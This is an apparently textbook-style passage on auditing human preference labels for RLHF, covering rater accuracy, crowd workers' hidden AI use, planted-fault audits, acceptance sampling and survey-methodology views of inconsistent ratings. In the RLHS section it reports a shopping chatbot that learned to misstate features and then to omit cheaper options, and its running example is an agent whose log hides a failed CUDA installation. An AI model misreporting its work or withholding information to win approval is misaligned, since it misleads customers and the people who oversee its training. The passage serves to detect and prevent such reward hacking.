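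Different groups of raters saw different parts of the assistant's work. Those who saw only its search results and quotations did better than unassisted raters when its verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and about as well when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%, a difference that chance could explain). Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong.

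In a later round, when the pool of raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and the full assessment with verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern on 122 difficult items, where one form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right but gave no significant gain when it was wrong. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) also found that language models' suggestions influenced crowd workers on subjective questions.

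These results report accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong. For hidden faults, we also need to know whether assistance reduces missed faults, false alarms or both. Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI measured both for computer code in 2024. Contractors who worked with a model trained to write critiques found about as many bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer bugs that did not exist. The contractors could read the code, so a critique could point to the bugs in it.

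A model that sees only the same incomplete log as the rater can make her miss more faults. Suppose she reports 30% of faulty logs and 10% of sound ones, as with the plain instructions in the earlier example. The model finds nothing wrong with any log, and she drops half her reports as a result. She now misses 85% of faults instead of 70%, and her false alarm rate falls from 10% to 5%. If one log in ten is faulty, her overall accuracy rises from 84% to 87%, so the model seems to have helped.

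### Workers who answer with AI

Some raters use language models without disclosing it. Huang and colleagues cite an early estimate that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used them for a summarising task. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for signs of this in an online survey about drones that 250 people took in July and August 2025. They flagged respondents who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted to using AI.

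In the standard version of the survey, Xu and Malkin flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. All participants had an approval rate above 98% on their platform, so this common filter did not keep the flagged participants out. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI, and some of those flagged may have been careless or dishonest in other ways. Still, the difference between the platforms is too large for a few misclassifications to explain.

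When people on Prolific were asked not to use AI, the number flagged fell from four of 50 to none, which could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce AI use, with an estimate of at least 27.5%, but 29.4% of participants in that version gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. The people suspected of using AI were not faster than the others, so speed did not help identify them.

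Preference labels are harder to check than written answers, since a click involves no pasted text. The survey also contained a multiple-choice question testing whether people had understood a paragraph. Leading chatbots answered it correctly, but only 67.4% of the suspected AI users did, compared with 90.9% of everyone else. Xu and Malkin think some of these people used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly on the rest. A developer could ask for a written reason with some labels, which would provide text and keystrokes to examine, though a suspicious reason doesn't establish how the worker chose the label.

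AI use also undermines the checks that compare raters with each other. If three of five raters copy their choice from the same model, the majority vote is always that model's answer, even though the developer paid five people. Software that estimates accuracy from agreement will give those three high scores, and a rule that pays raters for matching each other will reward them. If the model treats a silent log as a sign of success, all three will make that mistake on the same pairs.

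## Testing a sample of labels against what happened

Comparing raters with each other cannot reveal a mistake they all make, so the developer has to check some labels against facts the raters didn't have. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues recommend in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) that experts inspect a random sample, because datasets can contain a noticeable share of wrong labels even when raters agree closely. They found few projects that reported an error rate, and none of those gave a margin of error.

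### Where the facts can come from

An expert can read the full record of what the agent did and decide which of two pieces of behaviour was better. The expert should not see the rater's label first. This is slow, and experts miss things too. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed code written by a language model. They could run the code and look things up, and they took a median of about 50 minutes per answer, but language models still caught substantially more of the planted bugs. The researchers attributed this mainly to short reviews, and then to gaps in the contractors' knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. If a program can test a fact directly, such as whether CUDA works, its result is better evidence than an expert's reading of the log.

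A developer can also create the fault deliberately, and so know the right answer in advance. McAleese and colleagues had contractors edit ChatGPT's answers to add subtle bugs, then explain each bug as if they had found it in a review. For the CUDA task, the developer would redirect an installation's errors, make the installation fail, and pair the resulting log with a log of better behaviour.

If the consequences are not yet in any record, the developer can wait and see what happens. But outcomes also depend on luck and other people's decisions, so one bad result doesn't prove that the advice was bad. The developer needs many cases to judge whether it was.

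### How often raters are right about what they can see

To interpret a score on hidden faults, the developer needs to know how well raters do when nothing is hidden. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) asked crowd workers to watch pairs of clips of a simulated walker and choose the better example of standing, walking or running. The simulation has a reward formula for each task, so a program could label the same pairs by comparing the two clips' total rewards. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority's answer became the human label.

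The first round used the same 200 pairs for all three tasks. The researchers dropped 27 pairs that the crowd could not judge. On the rest, the crowd's label matched the program's 75% of the time for walking, 71% for standing and 58% for running. Some mismatches were ties, which the crowd could record and the program never did, so the figures probably understate how often people saw the difference. Even so, they give reason not to expect 95% accuracy just because everything is on the screen.

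The table shows how well the walker performed when trained on each kind of label. A score of 1 means it did as well as a walker trained directly on the reward formula.

| | Crowd's labels | Program's labels |
|---|---|---|
| **After the first round** | | |
| Standing | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Walking | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Running | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| **After the last round** | | |
| Standing | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walking | 0.80 | 0.91 |
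| Running | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The crowd's labels were better at the start, when the walker was moving more or less at random. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that the ties helped by keeping the reward model from learning strong preferences between two poor attempts. By the end, the crowd's labels were worse, although the raters agreed with each other much more. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, had risen from about 0.1 to 0.45. The researchers think that people struggle to guide a walker that is already close to the target. One walker trained on the crowd's labels for walking ran instead, with both feet off the ground in mid-stride.

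Keeping only the labels with the most agreement didn't help much. After one round, the 100 pairs with the highest agreement led to scores of 0.55 for standing and 0.56 for walking, while 100 random pairs led to 0.66 and 0.87. For running, the selected pairs did slightly better. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) also found that reward models for text summaries were more accurate when the training pairs covered a range of agreement.

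A known reward is a formula that somebody wrote, and raters sometimes improve on it. In *Uni-RLHF* (2024), crowd labels for the video game Breakout produced an average score of 33.5, compared with 3.0 for labels computed by a program, though the differences in some other games were within the noise. Christiano and colleagues found that human labels worked better than computed ones for a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because they had told raters to prefer a robot that stood upright. If raters disagree with the formula, an auditor should therefore look at some of the cases before blaming the raters.

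### Advice judged before and after its consequences

*RLHS* compared the same people's judgements before and after they learned the outcome. The study used two versions of a shopping chatbot based on Llama 3 8B, a small language model. Both were trained on comparisons of conversations in which a simulated customer asked for advice and decided whether to buy. For one version, the judge compared the conversations without knowing what happened next, while for the other, the judge first learned whether the purchase had the feature the customer needed.

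The researchers then recruited 200 people through Prolific and assigned each to one of ten shopping scenarios and one of the two chatbots. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but couldn't see the products' features. Participants asked the chatbot about features and prices, chose whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers said whether they would keep or return the product.

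The researchers measured the real benefit separately. It was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. Someone who pays $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,438 gets a benefit of 0.77.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate judgements | Chatbot trained on judgements after the outcome |
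|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction at once | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers of the first chatbot would have done better on average by leaving the shop without buying anything, but a developer with only the immediate ratings would have judged the chatbots equally good. Those customers' immediate satisfaction had no detectable correlation with their real benefit (p = 0.47). The chatbots differed significantly in later satisfaction, benefit and regret (p ≤ 0.00005 for each).

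These tests treat the 200 people as independent, but everyone in a scenario who asked the same chatbot the same question got the same ready-made reply. The result therefore depends more on the ten scenarios than on the 200 people, although the second chatbot did consistently better across the scenarios. Customers who didn't buy anything got no new information before their second rating, so they could not use it to mark a chatbot down for talking them out of a good purchase.

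The training labels came from a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, playing the customer. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the model's preference matched the majority's in all ten. With only ten scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate is wide, from 69% to 100%. The study shows that people's immediate ratings can miss bad advice, but it does not show how well training on crowd workers' own ratings made in hindsight would work.

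### When simulated consequences can stand in for real ones

Nobody has to buy a television for this method, because a language model can simulate what happens after the conversation. In simplified notation, the two kinds of judgement are

$$V_{\text{at once}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b_{\text{rater}}}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{simulated}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_{\text{model}}}[U(s)]$$

where U(s) is the benefit to the customer if the true situation is s. A rater who judges at once averages over her own beliefs, b, and the chatbot can make those more optimistic by claiming that a television has 8K resolution. The simulation averages over the simulator's beliefs, P. If the software keeps the conversation out of the simulator's input, the chatbot's claims cannot change those beliefs, and lying about the resolution no longer pays.

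The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate for this to help. When the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on immediate judgements, simulated customers' satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their real benefit fell to −0.71. The benefit was 0.18 when the larger model simulated outcomes, and still 0.12 when the chatbot's own small model did.

How far ahead the rater looks also matters. The researchers prove that, if she sees N steps of the consequences, what she misses can distort the difference in value between two policies by at most

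$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1} R}{1 - \gamma}$$

where R is the range of possible rewards per step and γ is again the weight on later rewards. With R at 1 and γ at 0.9, the bound is 9 points with no further steps, 3.1 after ten steps and 0.4 after thirty. The proof covers only the length of the view, so the consequences shown have to be accurate.

The paper includes a case in which a simulated outcome misled the training. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, and the outcome looked fine because the racks were adjustable and nothing showed that a cheaper option existed. The chatbot had stopped lying about features but still gained by leaving out information.

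The chatbot's claims can't distort the simulator's predictions, but other errors in the simulator can still do harm, because the chatbot can steer customers towards products the simulator overrates. If the simulator wrongly predicts that one brand never breaks, for example, training will favour recommending that brand. A simulator given only the silent log may well predict, wrongly, that CUDA will work.

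Asking raters to imagine the consequences is easier than finding out what happened, but they are still judging something they can't observe. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters ranked pieces of advice after imagining that someone had followed each piece consistently for a few months. This may make raters think harder, but what they imagine still depends on how convincing the advice was. Before relying on imagined consequences, a developer should compare a sample of them with real ones.

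### Working through an audit

Suppose a developer has 10,000 labelled pairs of installation logs. An expert reads the full records for 200 random pairs and finds 20 in which a hidden fault decides which log is better. The raters had chosen correctly in only 6 of those 20. Separately, the developer gives the raters 100 pairs with planted hidden faults, and they choose correctly in 30. These numbers are invented and match the raters' accuracy in the earlier example of majority voting.

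| | Correct labels | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs with no hidden fault | 144 of 180 | 80% | 74% to 85% |
| Random pairs with a hidden fault | 6 of 20 | 30% | 15% to 52% |
| All random pairs | 150 of 200 | 75% | 69% to 80% |
| Planted hidden faults | 30 of 100 | 30% | 22% to 40% |

A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. The ones in the table use a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

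$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of pairs and z is 1.96. Klie and colleagues prefer an exact method, which tends to give slightly wider intervals. It gives 12% to 54% for the 20 natural faults and 21% to 40% for the 100 planted ones.

The key comparison is with 50%, the rate for guessing, because raters who score below it teach the reward model to prefer the faulty behaviour. The interval for the 20 natural faults just includes 50%, so that result doesn't settle whether raters are doing this. The result for the planted faults does settle it, if raters treat planted faults like natural ones.

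Only the random sample can be used to estimate how common hidden faults are. They affect 10% of its 200 pairs, with an interval of 7% to 15%. In 14 pairs (7%), raters rewarded a hidden fault, which suggests about 700 such labels in the whole batch, and plausibly from 400 to 1,100. The expert would have to read about 1,000 pairs to find 100 natural faults, which would take more than 800 hours at 50 minutes per pair.

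The audit has to test the labels that will go into training. If the developer trains on majority votes, the audit has to check the majority's answer, because voting can make labels on hidden faults worse.

### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

McAleese and colleagues compared planted bugs with natural ones that a language model had produced by itself and raters had already caught. The planted bugs were harder to spot and more severe on average, and they were not typical of the model's mistakes. The natural bugs were typical in origin, but testing raters on them can overstate the raters' reliability because the set includes only bugs that someone noticed. The same researchers also used models trained to write critiques to find hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless", which gives some idea of what such a set leaves out.

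A planted fault should leave the same traces as a real one. Someone who deletes an error message from a log by hand may leave a gap in the line numbers, and raters may learn to look for gaps. Making the installation fail and letting the computer write the log is safer. McAleese and colleagues also trained models to tell altered code from unaltered code and found that small models did poorly. A developer could run a similar check, but should give the model only what raters see.

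The natural faults from the random sample can also be used to check whether the planted faults are easier to catch, though 20 is too few for a precise comparison. If raters had caught 60% of the planted faults and 30% of the natural ones, the gap would be about 2.6 times its standard error, and the developer should stop trusting the planted ones. If they had caught 45% of the planted faults and still 30% of the natural ones, the gap would be only 1.3 times its standard error, so planted faults that really were 15 points easier to catch could easily pass the check.

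Variety matters as well as number. If the 100 planted faults are 20 copies each of five kinds, raters who miss one copy will tend to miss the others. Survey statisticians adjust for this kind of clustering with

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where m is the number of copies of each kind and ρ is the correlation between results on copies of the same kind. With a correlation of 0.2, the 100 faults are worth only about 21 independent ones, which is hardly more than the random sample provided. Planting a hundred different faults takes more imagination, and developers can only plant faults they have thought of.

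Too many planted faults would also change how raters behave. If half the logs in a session contain a hidden failure, raters who notice will become suspicious, and their scores will no longer measure how well they do ordinary work. The developer can limit this by spreading the planted pairs thinly over many raters and sessions.

### Many cheap labels or a few costly ones

Checking labels against full records is so expensive that a developer might consider buying fewer labels, all based on full records. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites a price of $0.67 for one human preference label from a commercial service. If an expert earns $60 an hour and spends 50 minutes on a full record, a label based on it costs $50, about 75 times the commercial price. Auditing 200 pairs would then cost $10,000, more than the $6,700 for the whole batch of 10,000 labels.

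Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied a similar choice in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, where cheap labels cost a tenth as much as good ones. They trained Llama 3 8B to classify answers to questions as right or wrong. The good labels were correct, and the cheap ones came from a much smaller model that made mistakes. They trained Llama on the cheap labels first, then on the good ones. The table shows the best mix for each budget, averaged over three sets of questions.

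| Budget, in good labels | Share of labels that were cheap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | All | 60% |
| 65 | All | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| 4,097 | None | 87% |

With a budget of 257, this means roughly 1,200 cheap labels and 135 good ones. Cheap labels help at first because they are right more often than wrong. Once the model has learned most of what it can from them, spending the money on good labels helps more. Fewer good labels were needed to draw out the existing knowledge of Llama 3 70B, a larger model, and GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's training service accepted. These results favour fewer, better labels for large models, at least for questions the models can already answer.

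The cheap labels in this study came from a small model, though, and Mallen and Belrose say it is unclear how closely their tasks resemble ones that are hard for human experts. A small model tends to make mistakes on difficult questions, whereas raters mislabel behaviour with hidden faults because it looks better to them.

To see how much this matters, suppose full-view labels are right 95% of the time on hidden faults and partial-view labels 30% of the time. If the reward model trains on both together, it will favour the sound behaviour only if more than half of the combined labels do. The share s of full-view labels must satisfy

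$$0.95s + 0.30(1 - s) > 0.5$$

which means that s must be above 31%. At ten to one, 310 full-view and 690 partial-view labels cost as much as 379 full-view labels alone, which would be right 95% of the time. For hidden faults, the developer would do better without the cheap labels even if they were free. They may still be worth buying for everything that raters can see.

Mallen and Belrose also tried using the good labels on the examples where the model was least certain after training on cheap ones. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of 257, a gain about the size of the noise. This method could miss hidden faults entirely, because a model trained on misleading labels may be confidently wrong about them. Choosing some pairs at random guards against this.

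Later work also supports buying at least some labels based on the truth. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, worked out how to divide a budget between true values and cheaper judgements about which of two AI guesses is closer to the truth. If a true value costs ρ times as much as a preference, the developer can afford any mix with

$$\rho\, n_{\text{true}} + n_{\text{pref}} \le B$$

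where B is the budget in preferences. They show that without true values, or with a negligible share of them, the estimate need not approach the right answer however much data the developer collects. Preferences are worth adding only if they provide enough information for their price. In this model a preference always picks the closer guess, so true values are necessary even when raters never make mistakes.

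Experience with large datasets also suggests that collecting more labels does little to make up for a lack of care. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs to a small starting set barely improved a reward model, while adding carefully selected pairs improved it steadily. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) likewise recommends putting more effort into each comparison when human labels are scarce.

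A small set of good labels can sometimes be as useful as a larger one. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used 500 preference labels to fit a simple classifier to a language model's internal activity, then used the classifier to label many more pairs. The result was about as useful as 1,000 to 2,500 of the original labels. The 500 were ordinary preference labels, so the classifier would have copied any mistakes they shared. Starting from 500 full-view labels might instead apply the experts' knowledge to the other pairs, but only if the model's internal activity reflects the hidden fault.

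### Accepting, repairing or discarding a batch

The developer should set the pass mark before seeing any results. Klie and colleagues suggest acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing in which an inspector accepts a batch if a sample of n items contains at most c errors. The inspector chooses n and c so that

$$P(X \le c \mid p_{\text{good}}) \ge 1 - \alpha, \qquad P(X \le c \mid p_{\text{bad}}) \le \beta$$

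where X is the number of errors in the sample, p_good and p_bad are an acceptable and an unacceptable error rate, α is the risk of rejecting a good batch and β is the risk of accepting a bad one.

Suppose the developer tests each important kind of fault with 100 varied planted examples and allows at most 20 errors. Raters who are right 70% of the time would have about a 2% chance of passing, and raters who are right 85% of the time would have about a 7% chance of failing. The developer can save work by splitting the test into two smaller samples and using the second only if the first is inconclusive. Klie and colleagues found that acceptance sampling could need up to 50% fewer inspections than estimating the error rate, with similar guarantees.

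| Correct on 100 planted faults | What this suggests about the true rate | What to do with the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | Above 70% | Accept it |
| 61 to 79 | Better than guessing | Repair it by adding full-view labels |
| 40 to 60 | Could be no better than guessing | Repair it by showing raters more, relabelling and testing again |
| 39 or fewer | Worse than guessing | Discard it, unless a program can find the affected pairs |

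The pass mark of 80 suits a fault that does moderate harm. For an agent that handles other people's money, the developer might require a true rate above 95%, which takes more planted faults to establish. The expert needs to check a random sample whatever the score, because raters could catch every planted fault and still miss a common one that nobody thought of. If the expert finds such a fault, the developer should plant examples of it and test again before accepting the batch.

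The invented batch falls in the bottom row, with 30 correct answers out of 100. The developer may still be able to save most of it. Suppose a program finds 2,000 pairs in which at least one log doesn't mention CUDA, and the audit suggests that nearly all the hidden faults are among them. The developer can relabel those pairs by testing whether CUDA works, and keep the other 8,000 labels. If no program can pick out the affected pairs, about 700 labels reward hiding a failure and the developer doesn't know which ones, so the batch should not go into training.

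A repaired batch needs a test with new planted faults, because the developer designed the repair around the old ones. Later batches need their own audits, since raters may make more mistakes once the model has trained on human approval.

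## What survey research offers

An audit can show that raters chose correctly in only 30 of 100 pairs with a hidden fault, but it can't show why, and the right fix depends on the reason. Raters may have misread the question, skimmed the log, or assumed that the task succeeded because no problem was mentioned. Some may have wanted to say they couldn't tell but had no option to do so. Survey researchers have studied problems like these for decades, because they also rely on strangers giving quick answers to fixed questions.

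Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, argue that labelling is similar enough to a web survey for survey methods to improve it. In both cases, someone reads a prompt on a screen and picks from a short list of answers, and the data are only useful if the answers are accurate and come from suitable people. But a survey asks many questions, mostly about the person answering, and then ends, whereas a labelling task repeats one question about something else for as long as the rater keeps going.

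### Four steps to an answer

In 2000, Roger Tourangeau and colleagues set out a widely used model that divides answering a question into four steps. The table applies it to a survey question about doctor visits and to the choice between two CUDA logs.

| Step | "How often did you see a doctor last year?" | "Which agent did better?" |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Does a phone call count? | Does "better" mean a tidy log or working software? |
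| Recall | Remember the visits | Find the relevant lines, and remember what silence means for this installer |
| Judgement | Add them up, or estimate | Work out what probably happened, and weigh it |
| Response | Choose "3 to 5" | Choose A, B or "equally good" |

People can return to an earlier step, for example when the answer options change how they understand the question. A hidden fault interferes with the second step, recalling the relevant information, because the discarded error message is neither in the log nor in the rater's memory. Rewriting the question helps only with the first step, understanding it. The rater still has to choose an answer, so she relies on an assumption, and her label looks the same as one based on evidence.

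Many people also skip steps and settle for an answer that seems good enough, which survey researchers call satisficing. According to Eckman and colleagues, eye-tracking studies have found that people don't read every option in a long list, and they take more shortcuts as a survey goes on. They also tend not to open links to definitions, especially if they think they know what the term means. A rater who thinks she knows what a successful installation looks like will probably not click on the explanation, so it should be on the same screen as the question.

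Some survey respondents give wrong answers to save themselves work. If "yes" leads to five more questions, respondents learn to say "no". Raters can easily pick up the same habit if a labelling form asks for an explanation only when they report a fault. Those paid per task will soon find that it is quicker to report that a log is sound. The developer can avoid this by asking for an explanation after a random share of answers, whatever the rater chose.

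### Adding up the errors

Survey statisticians use a framework called total survey error to list every way an estimate can go wrong. Its two branches are measurement (whether the answers are right) and representation (whether the right people gave them). *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a short course for survey researchers, applies the framework to labelling and adds a third branch for the choice of items. The last column below applies the framework to the installation logs.

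| Source of error | In a survey | In a labelling task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | The question measures something else | The label reflects something else | Raters judge how tidy the log is |
| Measurement error | Interviewers influence answers | Raters' habits influence labels | A tired rater picks the shorter log |
| Coverage | The address list misses some homes | The platform lacks some kinds of people | Nobody there can recognise a redirected error |
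| Sampling | Chance decides whom the survey reaches | Chance or the developer decides who labels | This batch goes to five trusting raters |
| Participation | People who refuse differ from the rest | People who avoid the task differ from the rest | Programmers find the pay too low |
| Choice of items | No direct counterpart | The batch lacks some kinds of behaviour | No pair contains a redirected error |

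In its simplest form, which treats the random errors as independent, the arithmetic is

$$\text{mean squared error} = (B_1 + B_2 + \dots)^2 + V_1 + V_2 + \dots$$

Each B is a bias, an error that pushes the estimate in the same direction every time, and each V is a variance, the random part. Suppose half of all agents finished a job without trouble, but raters overlook hidden failures and on average put the share at 60%. The typical total error is about 11 percentage points with 100 independent judgements and still about 10 with 10,000, because extra judgements reduce only the random part.

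The biases can also partly cancel each other. If trusting raters raise the estimate by 10 points and a confusing question lowers it by 8, the total bias is only 2 points. Fixing only the question would increase the total bias to 10 points. Developers therefore need to test the final labels even when they improve just one part of the form.

Representation is a concern because whatever leads people to take on a task may also affect their answers. Eckman and colleagues give the example of a keen cyclist who is more willing than most to label photographs of cars parked in bike lanes, and also quicker to see a violation. They cite evidence that labels vary with raters' age, education, politics and country. Statisticians often deal with this by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups. Weighting could help with questions of taste, but it can't help if none of the raters can recognise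 a redirected error.

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, also treat RLHF as a form of survey research and conclude that current practice falls short of that field's standards. They single out whether labels measure the intended concept, which population the raters should represent, and how developers combine and interpret the answers. Their conclusion is based partly on a critical reading of OpenAI's public documents since 2017, so it reflects what developers disclose as well as what they do.

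### When there is no opinion to measure

Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many answers in political surveys did not reflect an actual opinion. He used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and on several issues their earlier answers poorly predicted their later ones. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

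In the simplest version of his explanation, a share s of people have a fixed view and everyone else picks at random. With two possible answers, the chance that someone answers the same way twice is

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

This offers a second explanation for the raters who repeated 68% of their choices after three days. They may have had a settled view of every pair and expressed it 80% of the time, but they would also have repeated 68% of their choices if they had a settled view of 36% of the pairs and guessed on the rest.

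Whether repeating questions is worth the money depends on which explanation is right. If raters have a view of every pair, the majority of five repeated answers recovers it 94% of the time. If they guess on 64% of the pairs, repeating those pairs wastes money. Asking three times can't distinguish the two explanations, because all three answers match 52% of the time under both. With four answers, an even split would occur in 15% of cases under the first explanation and 24% under the second, but developers would need many repeated pairs to detect that difference.

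A rater can also form a real preference on the spot. Paul Slovic's 1995 paper *The Construction of Preference* reviewed evidence that people often build preferences while answering, from whatever comes to mind. For example, people may choose A over B but give B the higher rating, and they respond differently to a 90% survival rate than to a 10% death rate. The experiment in which people defended chatbot answers they had rejected is also consistent with this. A rater who has just read about honesty may choose the installation log that records a failure, and on another day choose the tidy one.

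Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that answers that vary with context can still be useful. Someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, equivalent to a gap of 1.1 points in the Bradley-Terry formula, and a developer can reasonably train on it. They object when the variation comes from guessing, or from things the system shouldn't learn, such as the wording of the prompt or the order of the answers.

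Raters with firm opinions may also be judging different things. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Each can give the same answers every time, so checking their consistency won't reveal the problem. Nor will it reveal that a rater always reads "better" as "fewer errors in the log".

To find a consistent misreading, the developer has to ask raters what they took the question to mean, or compare groups of raters. Survey researchers look for questions that two groups answer differently even though the groups are alike on everything else the survey measures. If programmers and non-programmers agree about most logs but disagree about logs with no record of the behaviour, they are probably interpreting the missing record differently.

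Telling raters what "better" means solves part of the problem, but it changes what the labels measure. D'Alonzo and colleagues point out that RLHF raters receive instructions on what counts as good behaviour before they start, and compare this to content moderation, where staff apply a company's rules. Such instructions are appropriate when the question is whether CUDA works, but less so if the developer then describes the labels as what people want.

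Another option is to ask about each meaning separately. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* suggests collecting a different set of labels for each rule of judgement. For example, winning a lottery is a better outcome than losing, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision. A system trained on labels for both outcomes and decisions would learn more than one trained on either alone. For the logs, one set could cover how well the installation went and another how honestly the agent reported it.

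### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in two public datasets. For PRISM, people chatted with language models and scored the answers on a 100-point scale. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes these raters as 1,500 English-speaking crowd workers in 75 countries. For PluriHarms, 100 people scored, from 0 to 100, how harmful various requests to a chatbot were.

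The researchers used software to find similar items that the same person had scored, and called two scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, which is about one standard deviation of the differences in people's scores.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Inconsistent share for the median rater | 56% | 37% |

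The PRISM figures of 20% and 56% are poor estimates of how often people contradict themselves. The software compared prompts, and the same prompt can lead to different answers, which a rater has every reason to score differently. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, and 70 of those had answers that weren't identical. The median of 56% also seems to come from a larger pool, since an appendix counts 43,933 pairs at the same level of similarity, of which 55% were inconsistent.

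The researchers then kept only the 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. The scores in these cases differed by 35 points on average and by up to 90. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions. Another scored an accurate explanation of the rules for burying a geocache at 89 and then 15.

The researchers sorted the 44 cases by likely cause. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, including the greeting, and 14 to constructed preferences. In one of those 14, someone gave scores of 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, including one where a reply that only repeated the question was scored 47. The last seemed to reflect a real but unsettled view.

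These proportions describe only cases that the researchers selected for being inconsistent, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are. To sort the cases, the researchers also judged whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the item. They decided that nobody could have one about greetings, which helps to explain why they classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes. Some of those cases may have a simpler explanation, because PRISM participants scored several models' replies to their opening message side by side, and a plain greeting may look worse next to a warmer one.

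PluriHarms allowed a test of how wording affects scores. The researchers judged that three of seven pairs of similar requests asked for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points.

| Equivalent pair | People whose scores differed by more than 30 | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5% | 6.2 and 6.2 |
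| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 24% | 79.6 and 64.7 |

About as many people were inconsistent about the app as about the reactor. Their inconsistencies about the app nearly cancelled out, so the average of a large crowd would hardly depend on the wording. But the wording shifted the average for the reactor by 15 points, and hiring more people would not change that. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and some raters may have seen a real difference between them. Still, comparing the averages is an easy way to find out whether a larger crowd would help.

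In the other four pairs, the researchers thought one request was clearly more harmful. In 7.9% of 392 comparisons, people scored the less harmful one more than 15 points higher.

### Removing the inconsistent raters

The best-known result of the paper concerns what happens to verdicts when inconsistent raters drop out. For this, the researchers grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person and theme

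$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the person's scores}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. Raters with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the others. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each request and called the request harmful if most of them scored it above 50. They report that removing the inconsistent raters reversed the verdict for 18.6% of requests.

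An appendix reports that, compared with drawing from all raters, 17 verdicts flipped when only the consistent raters voted and 11 flipped when only the inconsistent ones did. PluriHarms has 150 requests, so the 18.6% figure appears to combine the two counts. If so, removing the inconsistent raters flipped about 11% of verdicts.

The ratio is also a questionable measure of inconsistency. If one person gives every request about privacy 90 points, and another gives the harmless ones 20 and the serious ones 90, the second person's scores vary more. She may therefore get the higher ratio, although she could be the more careful reader. This may partly explain why "consistent" raters seemed stricter. The finding shows that the choice of raters affects verdicts when only five people vote, but it doesn't establish that the remaining raters were more accurate.

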